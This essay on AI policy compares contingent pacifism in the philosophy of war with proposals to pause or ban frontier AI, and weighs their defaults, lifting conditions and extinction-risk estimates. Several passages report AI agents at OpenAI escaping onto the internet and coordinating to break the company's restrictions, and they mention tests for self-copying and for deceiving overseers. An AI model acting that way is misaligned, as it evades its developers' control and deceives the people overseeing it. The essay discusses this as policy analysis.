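# What evidence would justify conditional opposition to building frontier AI

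## Contingent pacifism and how it differs from absolute pacifism

Contingent pacifism is the view that a war could be justified, but that facts about actual wars make it very unlikely that any given one is. It lies between absolute pacifism, which rejects war in all circumstances, and just war theory, the older tradition that sets out conditions under which a state may fight. Contingent pacifism differs from absolute pacifism in that it depends on evidence about war. A contingent pacifist who learned that modern armies could spare bystanders would have to reconsider, while an absolute pacifist would still reject war.

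Many people who want to pause or ban frontier AI, meaning the most capable general AI systems of the day, hold a position similar to contingent pacifism. They object to building such systems under present conditions, but they do not think it is wrong in itself and would stop objecting if certain facts changed. Nobody seems to have made this comparison in print, so it is best treated as a way to analyse such positions. It is useful mainly because philosophers of war have had more than fifty years to work out what a position of this kind commits its holder to and where it tends to fail.

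### Three kinds of pacifism

*Varieties of Contingent Pacifism in War* (Bazargan 2014) gives the standard definitions. Absolute pacifists hold that waging war is always wrong in itself, regardless of the destruction and civilian deaths it usually causes. Conditional pacifists would allow a war that killed no non-combatants, but every modern war of any size kills some, so in practice they oppose all such wars. Contingent pacifists agree that non-combatants have a right to life that others must respect, but think this right can be overridden when enough is at stake. They argue that this condition is very probably not met in any given war, even one with a good cause.

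In *Conditional and contingent pacifism*, Parkin (2017) traces both positions to the same claims: war kills many innocent people, it matters little or not at all whether the killers intend those deaths or merely foresee them, and killing is worse than letting die. The two positions disagree about how much worse. Conditional pacifists think the duty not to kill always outweighs the duty to save, while contingent pacifists think it does so only up to some threshold, so the number of lives at stake matters to them in a way that it does not to conditional pacifists.

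An example from Bazargan shows the difference. Suppose a foreign government has begun to massacre one of its own ethnic minorities, and only an invasion will stop it. The invaders will kill some bystanders, however carefully they fight.

An absolute pacifist rejects military action even when it would protect people from severe and systematic abuses of their rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pacifism* cites the philosopher Michael Allen Fox, who accepts this position and argues that we should not use immoral acts to stop other immoral acts, even much graver ones.

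The contingent pacifist also opposes war, but only because it harms bystanders. McMahan (2010) suggests in *Pacifism and Moral Theory* that people with this view might accept a war fought entirely at sea or in outer space, away from bystanders.

A contingent pacifist judges a war by comparing how many innocent people it would kill with how many it would save. Parkin offers an illustrative weighting of 1 to 20, on which an invasion that killed 10,000 innocent people would have to save 200,000. If a massacre threatened a million people, and an invasion would save them while killing 10,000, a contingent pacifist who accepts this weighting has to support the war. Contingent pacifists expect such cases to be very rare, because wars big enough to save people on that scale also kill people on that scale.

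Philosophers use the terms "contingent pacifism" and "conditional pacifism" inconsistently. McMahan's "contingent pacifists" include people who would never knowingly kill one innocent person to save any number of others, and whom Bazargan would call conditional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the two words as near synonyms. Bazargan's own use of the term is also questionable in the case of Elizabeth Anscombe, whom Bazargan counts as a conditional pacifist because she thought it corrupt even to consider killing the innocent. Parkin reports that Anscombe attacked pacifists for ignoring the difference between intended and foreseen deaths, and someone who gives weight to that difference can accept many bystander deaths that are foreseen but not intended. Conditional opposition to AI rests on stated empirical claims and would end if they proved false, so despite its name it resembles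 contingent rather than conditional pacifism.

Fiala (2014), in *Contingent Pacifism and Contingently Pacifist Conclusions*, points out that a realist who opposes an invasion because it would cost too much is not a pacifist of any sort. Contingent pacifists object instead to the current system of war, which they think makes just wars unlikely. Similarly, someone who thinks a company released one AI model too early has not yet taken a position on whether anyone should build such models.

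### A principle, a premise and a verdict

May (2006), in *Grotius and Contingent Pacifism*, summarizes the argument for contingent pacifism as follows. It is rarely, if ever, permissible to kill innocent people. All wars kill innocent people or risk killing them, so wars are rarely, if ever, justified.

The conclusion does not follow. Suppose that killing an innocent person is justified only if it saves a vast number of others. Such justified killings would be very rare, but wars are where we would most expect to find them. The fact that every war kills innocent people is therefore no evidence of whether wars are among the exceptions. The contingent pacifist needs the stronger empirical premise that real wars kill too many people, for too little benefit, to be justified.

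Contingent pacifism has a moral part and a factual part, and its opposition to war depends on both. McMahan states the moral part most clearly: one may knowingly kill an innocent person only when that is necessary to prevent something vastly worse. This constraint is strong but not absolute. How strong it must be to rule out war depends on the facts. If wars generally killed as many innocents as they saved, almost any preference for not killing would rule them out. If they generally saved fifty for each one killed, the pacifist would have to require a ratio higher than fifty to one, which is harder to defend. Parkin thinks a moderate ratio is enough because the record of modern war is so bad.

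Parkin cites estimates that the wars and conflicts of the twentieth century killed 136 to 148 million people. By another estimate, hostilities directly killed about 87 million people, 54 million of them civilians. In the first years of the most recent Iraq War, between three and ten civilians died for every soldier, depending on the source.

These numbers are terrible, but they do not measure what the premise is about. McMahan distinguishes between a war in the sense of everything that all the belligerents do, such as the Second World War, and a war in the sense of what one side does, such as Britain's war against the Axis. Only a war in the second sense can be just or unjust. The 54 million civilian deaths include those caused by aggressors, whose wars no just war theorist would defend. To test the premise, we would want to know how many innocents the side with the better cause killed, how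 many it saved, and perhaps how many the enemy killed in response. Nobody can observe the number saved, since it depends on what would have happened without the war. Parkin runs into this problem with the Second World War, in which fighting directly killed about 39 million people. Parkin asks whether more innocents would have died had the Allies stayed out, calls the answer murky, and stops short of condemning the Allies, which seems right. The figures are a good reason to be suspicious of war in general, but they do not show that hardly any defensive war could meet a threshold of 1 to 20.

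May approaches the factual part differently, using the death penalty as an example. One can believe that the worst murderers deserve to die and still oppose capital punishment because real courts convict the wrong people. May calls someone who reasons this way a contingent abolitionist. Such a person does not object to executing the guilty, and would even hope that the executions that do take place are of guilty people.

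There should therefore be something that would change a contingent opponent's mind, and May names it. War might become permissible if weapons became so precise, and intelligence so good, that an army could tell guilty soldiers from innocent ones. May adds that no army can currently do this. The standard is very demanding, perhaps too demanding for anyone ever to meet, but an absolute pacifist could not offer one at all.

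### The Department of Terrorism

On Bazargan's account, contingent pacifists believe that some past wars were permissible and that there will probably be more permissible wars. This makes it unclear how their view differs from a pessimistic version of just war theory, and whether it should be called pacifism.

Bazargan places the pacifism at the level of policy and argues for it by comparing war with terrorism. Terrorism is morally appalling, yet in very rare circumstances an act of terrorism might be permissible, or even obligatory. It does not follow that a government should have a Department of Terrorism, with trained terrorists on the public payroll in case they are needed. Bazargan argues that, if contingent pacifism is right, the same reasoning applies to war.

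The comparison works because an institution handles many cases, and the people who run it will misjudge some of them. Suppose, for illustration, that one proposed attack in a thousand would be permissible and that the department judges each case correctly nine times out of ten. Out of a thousand proposals, it will wrongly approve about a hundred, and it will probably also approve the one permissible attack. Someone can therefore be quite sure that a permissible case exists and still think the department should not exist.

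But armies do things that terrorists on standby would not. A state that waits for an invasion before it raises an army will probably lose, and an army can deter attacks without ever fighting. So one could agree with Bazargan that permissible wars are very rare and still want to keep the means to fight one. Parkin lists opposition to amassing military resources as a separate doctrine, institutional pacifism. Going from "almost no war is justified" to "we should not maintain the capacity for war" requires the further empirical claim that keeping the capacity does more harm than it prevents. Bazargan's comparison relies on that claim more than it supports it.

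Bazargan also distinguishes two versions of contingent pacifism, which depend on different evidence. On the proportionality-based version, almost all wars with just causes are wrong because they do too much harm to innocent people for the good they achieve. On the epistemic-based version, which Bazargan prefers, governments so often mistake unjust wars for just ones that we should adopt a strong presumption against going to war, and a stronger one for governments with a history of error or deceit.

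### Where the view came from

Bertrand Russell, who supported the war against Nazi Germany, described the idea in 1943 under the name "relative political pacifism", the view that very few wars are worth fighting. John Rawls used the phrase "contingent pacifism" in 1971, in section 58 of *A Theory of Justice*, while discussing when a citizen may refuse military service. Rawls thought that the aims and conduct of states at war, especially large and powerful ones, could be so likely to be unjust that a person might reasonably refuse to serve at all for the foreseeable future. He concedes the possibility of a just war, "but not under present circumstances" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). His objection is based more on how states behave than on how many people wars kill.

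In a 2006 paper, May credits McMahan with coining the term "contingent pacifism" in the 1990s, apparently overlooking Rawls. May derives the position from Hugo Grotius, the Dutch jurist whose 1625 treatise is a founding text of international law, even though Grotius defended just wars. Grotius also held that nobody may kill a person who has not personally done wrong, and most soldiers, even on the wrong side, are only following orders. May combines this with a condition from the Spanish theologian Francisco Suárez, that a just war must use a proper method. If a state may start a war only when it can expect to fight it by permissible means, and almost no means are permissible, then it may start almost no wars. May acknowledges that Grotius might not have noticed this implication.

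After Rawls, *Contingent Pacifism and the Moral Risks of Participating in War* examined what the view means for soldiers who must decide whether to take part. May (2015) then devoted a book to the view, *Contingent Pacifism*. Its guiding idea closely follows Rawls's wording, but May adds that past wars are unlikely to have been just either.

McMahan, an opponent, gives the most careful statement of the case for contingent pacifism, which he considers the most plausible form of pacifism. He shows how people can commit themselves to it unintentionally. Many philosophers deny that a killer's intentions affect whether the killing is permissible. Suppose they also accept that an army may kill ten bystanders as a side effect of saving fifty people. Then they must accept that it may kill ten bystanders on purpose, as a means of saving fifty, which would permit terrorism. To avoid this, they have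 to require that far more people be saved, until killing ten is wrong even to save a hundred, or perhaps five hundred. Few real wars could meet that standard, so these philosophers must also reject nearly all war.

McMahan responds that intentions do matter, and argues separately that the pacifist's constraint is too strong to be believable. People risk killing pedestrians whenever they drive to the cinema, yet no contingent pacifist seems to think that driving is wrong. Bazargan replies that McMahan extends the constraint too quickly from certain deaths to small risks. Nearly all worries about AI concern risk, so this exchange applies to AI more directly than any other part of the literature.

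In *On Pacifism* (Blog of the APA, 2026), the legal philosopher Victor Tadros argues that contingent pacifism requires too much confidence. He classes Martin Luther King as a contingent pacifist and admires how King lived, but rejects the doctrine. According to Tadros, a contingent pacifist must believe in nonviolence for the foreseeable future, across circumstances that vary enormously and are hard to assess. Probably no one can be confident, for example, that force will never be needed to keep a nuclear weapon from a terrorist group. But Tadros is objecting to the thesis that violence is always wrong in the real world, which is stronger than Bazargan's. Bazargan claims only that any given war is very unlikely to be permissible, and one exception does not refute that. The objection still applies to anyone who treats "very unlikely" as "never".

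### Terms for the AI case

Applying this structure to AI requires a few definitions. Frontier AI means the most capable general AI systems at a given time, and the work of building more capable ones. Superintelligence is AI that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend, so a highly capable system can still be badly aligned. Recursive self-improvement is AI doing a growing share of the work of building its more capable successors.

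As of December 2026, the most capable AI systems can work as agents, carrying out a task over many steps instead of answering one question at a time. They often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI also writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research.

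## What a conditional position on frontier AI has to specify

"We should not build this yet" is a conditional objection to AI, but nobody could act on it without knowing what it covers and what would end it. Contingent pacifists have had to answer the same questions about war, and their answers suggest seven things a complete position should include.

### The seven elements

A conditional position on frontier AI has to specify what it opposes. Narveson, in *Contingent Pacifism*, a critical review of May's book of the same name, recalls a man who fired on students from a tower at the University of Texas until police killed him. A contingent pacifist would presumably not object to what the police did, so the objection must be to war in the usual sense, with sizable armies seizing or defending objectives, rather than to all lethal force. Similarly, an opponent of AI could oppose all training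 of frontier models, only superintelligence, or only the automation of AI research. A ban on frontier training would halt the leading companies immediately. A ban on superintelligence might not affect them for some time, while a ban on automated research would make them change how they already work.

The moral principle is separate from the empirical claims. For AI, the counterpart of Parkin's ratio of lives taken to lives saved is the chance of catastrophe that developers may justifiably impose on everyone else for a given benefit. A person who estimates the chance at 1 percent is making an empirical claim, which becomes an objection only if that person also holds that 1 percent is too much.

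The other four elements concern what happens as evidence comes in. The default is the verdict that holds while evidence is lacking. A trigger is a finding that should start or strengthen the opposition, and a lifting condition is a finding or event that should end it. For example, precise enough weapons and intelligence would end May's opposition to war. The fourth element is who judges whether a trigger or lifting condition has occurred. Without an agreed judge, a company with a model to sell will probably say it has met the lifting condition, and its opponents will probably deny it.

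The conditions for lifting a pause matter even to people who want one immediately. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has worried that fear of AI could grow until all development becomes taboo or illegal, so that nobody ever gets the benefits. The campaign group PauseAI takes this risk seriously in *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*, which proposes stating clearly, in advance, when development should resume.

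### "No, until shown safe" and "yes, until shown dangerous"

When evidence is thin, as it is for frontier AI, the conclusion depends mostly on the default. Some people would prohibit building a system until somebody has produced enough evidence that it is safe. Others would let developers carry on until somebody produces evidence that they should stop.

Suppose a company wants to train a new model, and nobody knows how to test whether it would deceive the people overseeing it. Two people who agree about every known fact could still reach opposite verdicts. Someone who holds "no, until shown safe" would stop the company because there is no evidence of safety, while someone who holds "yes, until shown dangerous" would let it go ahead because there is no evidence of danger.

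The two defaults also risk different mistakes. "No, until shown safe" makes people more likely to judge a system too dangerous to build or release when it is safe enough (mistaken alarm), while "yes, until shown dangerous" makes them more likely to judge a system safe when it is not (mistaken clearance). The better default depends on how often each mistake would happen and how bad it would be.

### Six statements and proposals

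The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, published two of the best-known statements. Its open letter of March 2023 called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model (Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*). In October 2025 the institute launched a statement against superintelligence. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) gives its text.

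PauseAI wants an international treaty to stop the largest general models. In 2023, some safety researchers instead proposed a conditional pause, in which a developer would stop only when its system reached a set level of danger in a test. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Two months later, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause, so it appears in two rows of the table.

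| Statement or proposal | Target | Default | Trigger | Lifting condition | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | No, for at least six months | None; starts at once | The passing of time | AI companies, or governments if companies do not act |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Superintelligence | No, until shown safe | None; starts at once | Scientific consensus on safety and control, plus public buy-in | Scientists and the public, by no stated procedure |
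| PauseAI | Large general models above set thresholds | No, until shown safe | None; starts at once | Consensus that people can align AI of any power, plus institutions to build it carefully | Parties to a treaty |
| Conditional pause, 2023 | Systems that reach a set level of danger | Yes, until shown dangerous | A set score on a standard test | Evidence that the danger will not arise | Regulators |
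| *Pacing the Frontier* | Nothing yet | Yes | None stated | None stated | Not stated |
| The Act: ban | Superintelligence and systems with "precursor" traits | No, permanently | A listed trait | None | Department of AI |
| The Act: pause | Systems above a threshold of training computation | No, until rules exist | None; starts at once | The department has its staff and its rules | Department of AI |

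The table has no columns for the moral principle or the empirical claims. Most of the six positions come with some empirical claims, but none specifies how much risk would be acceptable for how much benefit. PauseAI accepts that the risks must be balanced against the costs of pausing, and it thinks the chance of catastrophe is already high enough to justify a pause, but it gives no number for either. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the 2025 statement, described it as only a request for "adequate safety measures" on a technology that its developers say might well cause human extinction. That leaves open what would be adequate. One signatory might accept a risk of one in a thousand and another only one in a million, and they would discover the disagreement only when the evidence came in.

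The 2023 letter's request was for a six-month pause. That period could end without anyone learning anything about safety, so the request on its own does not specify which findings would justify resuming. It was clearer about who should act. A draft bill on data centers from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes the letter's demand for a public and verifiable pause that includes all key actors, with a government moratorium if the companies were slow to act.

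The 2025 signatories set two conditions instead of a time limit: "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build superintelligence "safely and controllably", and "strong public buy-in". These are proper conditions for lifting a prohibition, but the signatories did not say what share of scientists makes a consensus or how much public support counts as strong, or who would measure either. In a poll that the institute released with the statement, 64 percent of Americans thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. It is unclear whether the signatories would have counted 64 percent in favor of going ahead as strong buy-in.

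The definition of the target also varies. The text introducing the statement describes AI that significantly outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while Hardin's press release uses "most". A system could meet the looser definition years before the stricter one. Under either definition, a policy with a strict default may not be strict overall. thezvi, who signed the statement, reads it as leaving ordinary AI alone and stopping only work with a substantial chance of directly producing a superintelligence. A conditional pause has a more permissive default, but it could stop a company sooner if the test were hard to pass.

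Dean Ball, a policy analyst, objected to the conditions for lifting the ban. In an exchange that thezvi reproduces, Ball said he would have kept silent if the signatories had written that we should never build superintelligence. He objected to waiting until it is "proven safe" because he could not see how existing research would continue. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed, was surprised because he imagined that the statement's drafters had included the condition as a concession to people like Ball.

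Ball has a point. Unlike a flat ban, a ban that ends when somebody demonstrates that superintelligence can be safe gives people a reason to attempt the demonstration, and the most direct way to study a very capable system is to build one. PauseAI's partial answer is to approve particular training runs when people can assure their safety, so that researchers can learn from larger systems.

PauseAI also has the most exact target. It would stop general models that have more than 10^12 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), use more than 10^25 calculations in training, or are likely to exceed GPT-4's capabilities. Developers passed GPT-4 long ago, so this covers every frontier model. PauseAI's condition for resuming development is less exact. In one place it asks for "a good enough consensus" that people know how to align AIs however powerful they are, and in another it wants development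 to resume once "provably safe AI" is possible. Proof is a much stricter standard than consensus. Aviation engineers, for example, agree that airliners are safe enough to fly without having proved that the next one won't crash.

A conditional pause comes closest to a complete position. A regulator might test, for example, whether a model can copy itself to other computers and keep itself running without human help. Once a model reached the agreed score, its developer would have to stop until it could show that the danger would not arise. Supporters add that safety researchers would get stronger models to study before any pause. The weakness is that development continues by default, so if the test misses the ability it is supposed to detect, no pause follows.

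*Pacing the Frontier*, a statement signed by AI company employees, asks the US government to support an international effort to create the tools for pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. It does not yet oppose building anything. The think tank IFP reads the statement as claiming that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would pose serious risks, and that building the option to pace is a good way to address them. A reader who accepts all three claims still does not know when to use that option, because the statement names no finding that should start or end a slowdown. This vagueness probably helps explain why the signatories include both Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wrote in a personal comment that "we must coordinate to slow down the race" to survive.

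### A permanent ban with temporary reasons

The Act is the hardest of the six to classify. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), its pause would cover systems trained with 10^25 or more operations and would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. This condition depends on government action rather than on findings about AI, so it could be met even if everything the department's staff had learned in the meantime was alarming. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that developers would then need federal approval before deploying an advanced system. The opposition would therefore turn into licensing once the pause ended.

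The ban on superintelligence is permanent, and neither the sponsors' summary nor the press accounts mention anything that would end it. Yet the sponsors justify it with facts that could change. The announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, describes more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI that got onto the internet on their own and coordinated to break the company's restrictions. Sanders proposes to ban systems "that humanity cannot fully control". If researchers learned how to control such systems, this argument would no longer hold, but the ban would remain in place.

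Some of the bill's supporters seem closer to contingent pacifism than the bill itself is. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer whom Cappelletti quotes, calls a ban a positive change "for the foreseeable future", which is close to Rawls's wording about military service. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus opposes the bill partly because its ban is permanent, but in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) he accepts that we may need a pause, perhaps for several years, until we have much better ideas about regulation and alignment.

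The ban's target is also much wider than its name suggests. In their early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar counted AI as superintelligence if it merely matched human performance across a broad range of tasks. According to Stan, the introduced bill covers systems that beat human performance in most domains. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would also ban any system with a "precursor" trait, such as the capacity to deceive humans or to modify its own functions. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes another such trait from the bill, the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research.

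The sponsors have claimed that today's models can automate research. By their account, the permanent ban already covers systems that the pause would only delay. Those systems would stay illegal after the department wrote its rules, unless their developers removed that ability. Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone. In the interview that Reason cites, he wanted it to apply "until we have better control on the situation", which is a condition for lifting it, though a vague one.

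### Is this only careful regulation?

Narveson suspects that contingent pacifism is not a distinct view from just war theory. By May's own account, the two camps use much the same criteria, so they seem to disagree only about how many wars meet them, with contingent pacifists accepting fewer. May says the difference lies in the need to weigh the likely deaths of everyone affected against the military objectives, but Narveson answers that no reasonable Western leader would dispute that need.

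The parallel objection is that conditional opposition to AI is only careful regulation. Russell largely accepts this, since he describes the 2025 statement as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Drug regulators forbid the sale of a new drug until its maker has shown that it is safe and effective, and nobody calls them opponents of medicine. So a default of "no, until shown safe" is not enough to make someone an opponent.

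A contingent pacifist can reply that a standing presumption against a practice differs from judging its cases one by one. Suppose, for illustration, that safe systems are nine times as likely as unsafe ones to pass a certain test, and that a new system passes. An inspector who began with even odds that the system was safe should now be 90 percent confident that it is. One who began by thinking that only one such system in a hundred is safe should be about 8 percent confident. Both have reasoned correctly about the same case, but only the first will approve the system. A presumption can therefore change the verdict even between people who share a moral principle.

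Narveson could accept all of this. The inspectors follow the same rule and differ over one number, and he thought the same of May and the just war theorists. This seems right as a point about principle, since a careful regulator should also start from realistic odds.

The remaining practical difference is whether to hear individual cases at all. A drug company may apply for approval whenever it has a drug to sell. Under the 2025 statement, a developer with excellent evidence about one superintelligence would get no hearing, because lifting the prohibition depends on what scientists in general agree on. Refusing all hearings makes sense if inspectors often err and if one mistaken clearance could do more harm than all the correct ones do good. Someone who doubts those claims should prefer a strict regulator. By this test, the 2025 signatories are opponents, despite what Russell says, and a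 conditional pause is a form of regulation.

### Where the comparison with war breaks down

War and AI differ most in the evidence available for setting the inspectors' starting odds. A contingent pacifist can base a presumption against war on a long, if imperfect, record of past wars. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so no record shows whether one in a hundred would be safe, or ninety-nine. The presumption against superintelligence has little evidence behind it, because incidents like the one at OpenAI involved much weaker systems.

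The record since the 2023 letter counts somewhat against opposing all frontier training. Developers have released one model after another, and none has caused a catastrophe on the scale that campaigners for a pause fear. This is some reason to expect that the next release will not cause one either, but it is much weaker evidence about a system that differs from its predecessors in a relevant way, such as being able to outwit the people who test it.

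War also kills innocent people with near certainty, whereas building AI imposes a risk of killing them. Anyone who applies the pacifist's constraint on killing to AI therefore has to take a side in McMahan and Bazargan's dispute about small risks. The two cases can also differ in whether people consent. Narveson defends volunteer armies by arguing that a right to life includes the right to risk one's life for some purpose. Bystanders in a bombing have no such choice, while the public could choose to run a risk for AI's possible benefits. The 2025 signatories' demand for public buy-in therefore makes sense for AI in a way it would not for bombing. But a majority that accepts the risk accepts it for everyone who voted no, and for people in other countries, so a vote would weaken the objection without removing it.

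Some of the people killed in war are attackers. Narveson thinks soldiers may kill enemy soldiers who are trying to kill them, even if many of those enemies are in some sense innocent. May gives more weight to soldiers' rights, and much of his case against war depends on them. An opponent of AI doesn't have to settle this dispute, because hardly anyone an AI catastrophe would kill has attacked anybody. In this respect, the case against AI is easier to make than the case against war.

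Refusing to build AI also has different consequences from refusing to fight. Somebody starts every war, as Narveson points out, and refusing to fight may mean letting the aggressor win. He asks whether the Poles were wrong to resist in 1939. A company that declines to build superintelligence abandons nobody to an invader, unless a rival builds it instead. The company does give up whatever good the system would have done. That could be a great deal, though the campaigners Hardin quotes expect that controllable tools for particular problems, in areas such as health or energy, could supply much of it.

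## The argument from disproportionate risk

The most direct argument against building frontier AI is that its danger is out of proportion to the good it would do:

1. Building frontier AI imposes a risk of death on people who have not agreed to it.
2. Imposing such a risk is permissible only for the sake of a much greater good.
3. Frontier AI development, as companies now carry it out, does not meet that standard.
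4. So building frontier AI is impermissible for now.

This argument is the AI counterpart of the proportionality-based version of contingent pacifism. Premise 2 is a moral claim, but the other two premises are mostly factual, which is why the conclusion is qualified with "for now".

Premise 1 is the easiest to defend. In September 2026 a safety researcher at Anthropic put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10 percent (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). A departing employee accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" (Tom's Hardware, *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*). The public knows about the danger. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) describes a poll in which about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk. But people can know about a risk without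 agreeing to it, and nobody has asked most of the people AI might kill whether they accept this one.

We do not always need people's consent before we endanger them, though. For example, we may drive without asking everyone we put at risk. Whether AI companies may also endanger people without their consent depends on premise 2.

### May one risk a life to save a life?

Bazargan gives a numerical version of McMahan's objection that the pacifist's constraint would forbid everyday risks. Suppose it is wrong to kill one innocent person even to save a hundred others. If we divide both the harm and the benefit by a hundred, it must also be wrong to expose an innocent person to a 1 percent risk of death to save someone else's life, which seems absurd.

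McMahan gives the example of a witness who can stop a deadly attack only by killing the attacker. The witness is at least 99 percent sure that the attacker is guilty, but there is a small chance that he is defending himself against an earlier assault. McMahan thinks the witness is permitted to intervene, but that a contingent pacifist would have to stand by. The example makes the risk a little too easy to justify, because the person at risk is almost certainly guilty, unlike the people an AI catastrophe would kill. McMahan's driving example is closer to the AI case, since small children who might wander into the road have accepted no risk.

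Bazargan objects that dividing by a hundred assumes that the benefit needed to justify a risk rises in proportion to the risk, when it may rise faster. For instance, justifying a 50 percent risk of killing someone might require preventing more than ten times as much harm as justifying a 5 percent risk would. A pacifist could then forbid killing one person to save a hundred and still allow a 1 percent risk of killing one person to save another.

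This reply shows only that the pacifist's position is consistent. Bazargan also doubts that the constraint is as strong as pacifists think, and says they still need to give an argument for it. Without one, the two sides are at best "at an impasse".

### The same risk to everyone

Suppose that killing one person for certain is justified only if it saves a hundred. If the requirement falls in proportion to the risk, imposing a 1 percent risk of death on one person requires saving one life. AI that imposed the same risk on everyone alive would have to save 8.2 billion lives, the entire population. Hardly any technology could meet that standard.

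Suppose Bazargan is right and the requirement rises with the square of the risk. A 1 percent risk to one person then requires saving only a hundredth of a life, and the same risk to everyone requires saving 82 million lives. About that many people die in sixteen months at the current rate of about 170,000 deaths a day. A superintelligence that was good at medicine might plausibly save that many.

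Bazargan's reply therefore helps a pacifist more than it helps an opponent of AI. The requirement is highest for the near-certain deaths of war and lowest for a small risk from AI. On this curve, an opponent who thinks the risk is 10 percent can demand a benefit of 8.2 billion lives, but one who thinks it is 1 percent can demand only 82 million. The square is only an example, but any curve on which ordinary driving is permissible will also set a low requirement for small risks.

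An opponent could answer that a small risk of killing everyone at once is worse than the sum of separate risks to each person. If 8.2 billion people each ran a separate 1 percent risk, about 82 million would die and the rest would survive. If AI had a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, the expected number of deaths would be the same, but there might be no survivors. The economist Charles Jones treats the two cases as equal in his models but acknowledges that many people feel they are not. The difference seems a good reason to be stricter about extinction, but it concerns what humanity would lose, not any one person's right not to be killed.

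### How much must a year of waiting achieve?

Because conditional opponents want only to wait, the relevant comparison is between building now and building later.

Suppose that a superintelligence would prevent 20 million deaths a year, about a third of all deaths. Waiting a year would then cost 20 million lives. It would save lives only by lowering the chance that AI kills everyone. If waiting lowers that chance by some amount, the expected number of lives saved is that amount multiplied by 8.2 billion. The two sides balance when

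20 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.0024, or 0.24 percentage points.

Waiting a year for safety work would save more lives than the delay would lose if the work cut the risk from 5 percent to 4.7 percent, but fewer if it cut the risk only to 4.9 percent.

This calculation treats all deaths alike. But a developer whose system kills people has caused their deaths, while a developer who waits has only allowed people to die of disease. If a death caused counts as much as ten deaths allowed, the break-even point falls to 0.024 percentage points, and if it counts as much as twenty, to 0.012 percentage points.

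The developer seems to deserve the extra blame even if its AI system kills people against its wishes, though this is disputable. Bazargan argues that invaders who provoke the enemy into killing its own citizens must count those deaths, but at their ordinary weight. The extra weight applies only to people the invaders kill directly. If the developers were like these invaders, the break-even point would return to 0.24. But the comparison is weak, because the enemy soldiers existed before the invasion and made their own choice, whereas the developers would have made the system and chosen to run it. The developers seem more like engineers whose dam bursts. Bazargan's view fits better when a terrorist misuses a system that its developers tried to secure.

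The distinction between killing and letting die also weakens the case for a government ban. A company that waits lets people die, but a government that forbids companies to build stops a rescue, which is closer to killing. A ten-to-one ratio therefore better supports a company's decision to stop than a legislature's decision to stop everyone.

### Estimates of catastrophe

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024), the largest survey on the subject, questioned 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. One question asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher because some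 respondents gave very large numbers.

The wording of the question seems to have made little difference. According to the *FAQ* from AI Impacts, which ran the survey, there were four versions of the question, and one had a median answer of 10 percent while the others had medians of 5 percent. A version limited to the next hundred years had a mean of 14.4 percent. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites another result from 2023, that 38 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at all tasks.

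Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticizes the survey and connects it to effective altruism, a movement whose critics say that its focus on speculative dangers distracts from present ones such as discrimination. This does not show that the answers were too high, though it may be a fair complaint about priorities. A more serious difficulty for premise 1 is that the question combined extinction with disempowerment, so some respondents may have been imagining that humans would permanently lose control but survive.

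The answers also depend heavily on who is answering. When researchers asked the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard a similar question, the median answer was between 40 and 60 percent. People who attend such an event are probably more worried than most. Named experts disagree even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01 percent, by the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, to 99.9 percent, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer, gives 20 percent, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic gives 10 to 25 percent. They do not all define catastrophe the same way, but differences in definition could not explain such a wide gap.

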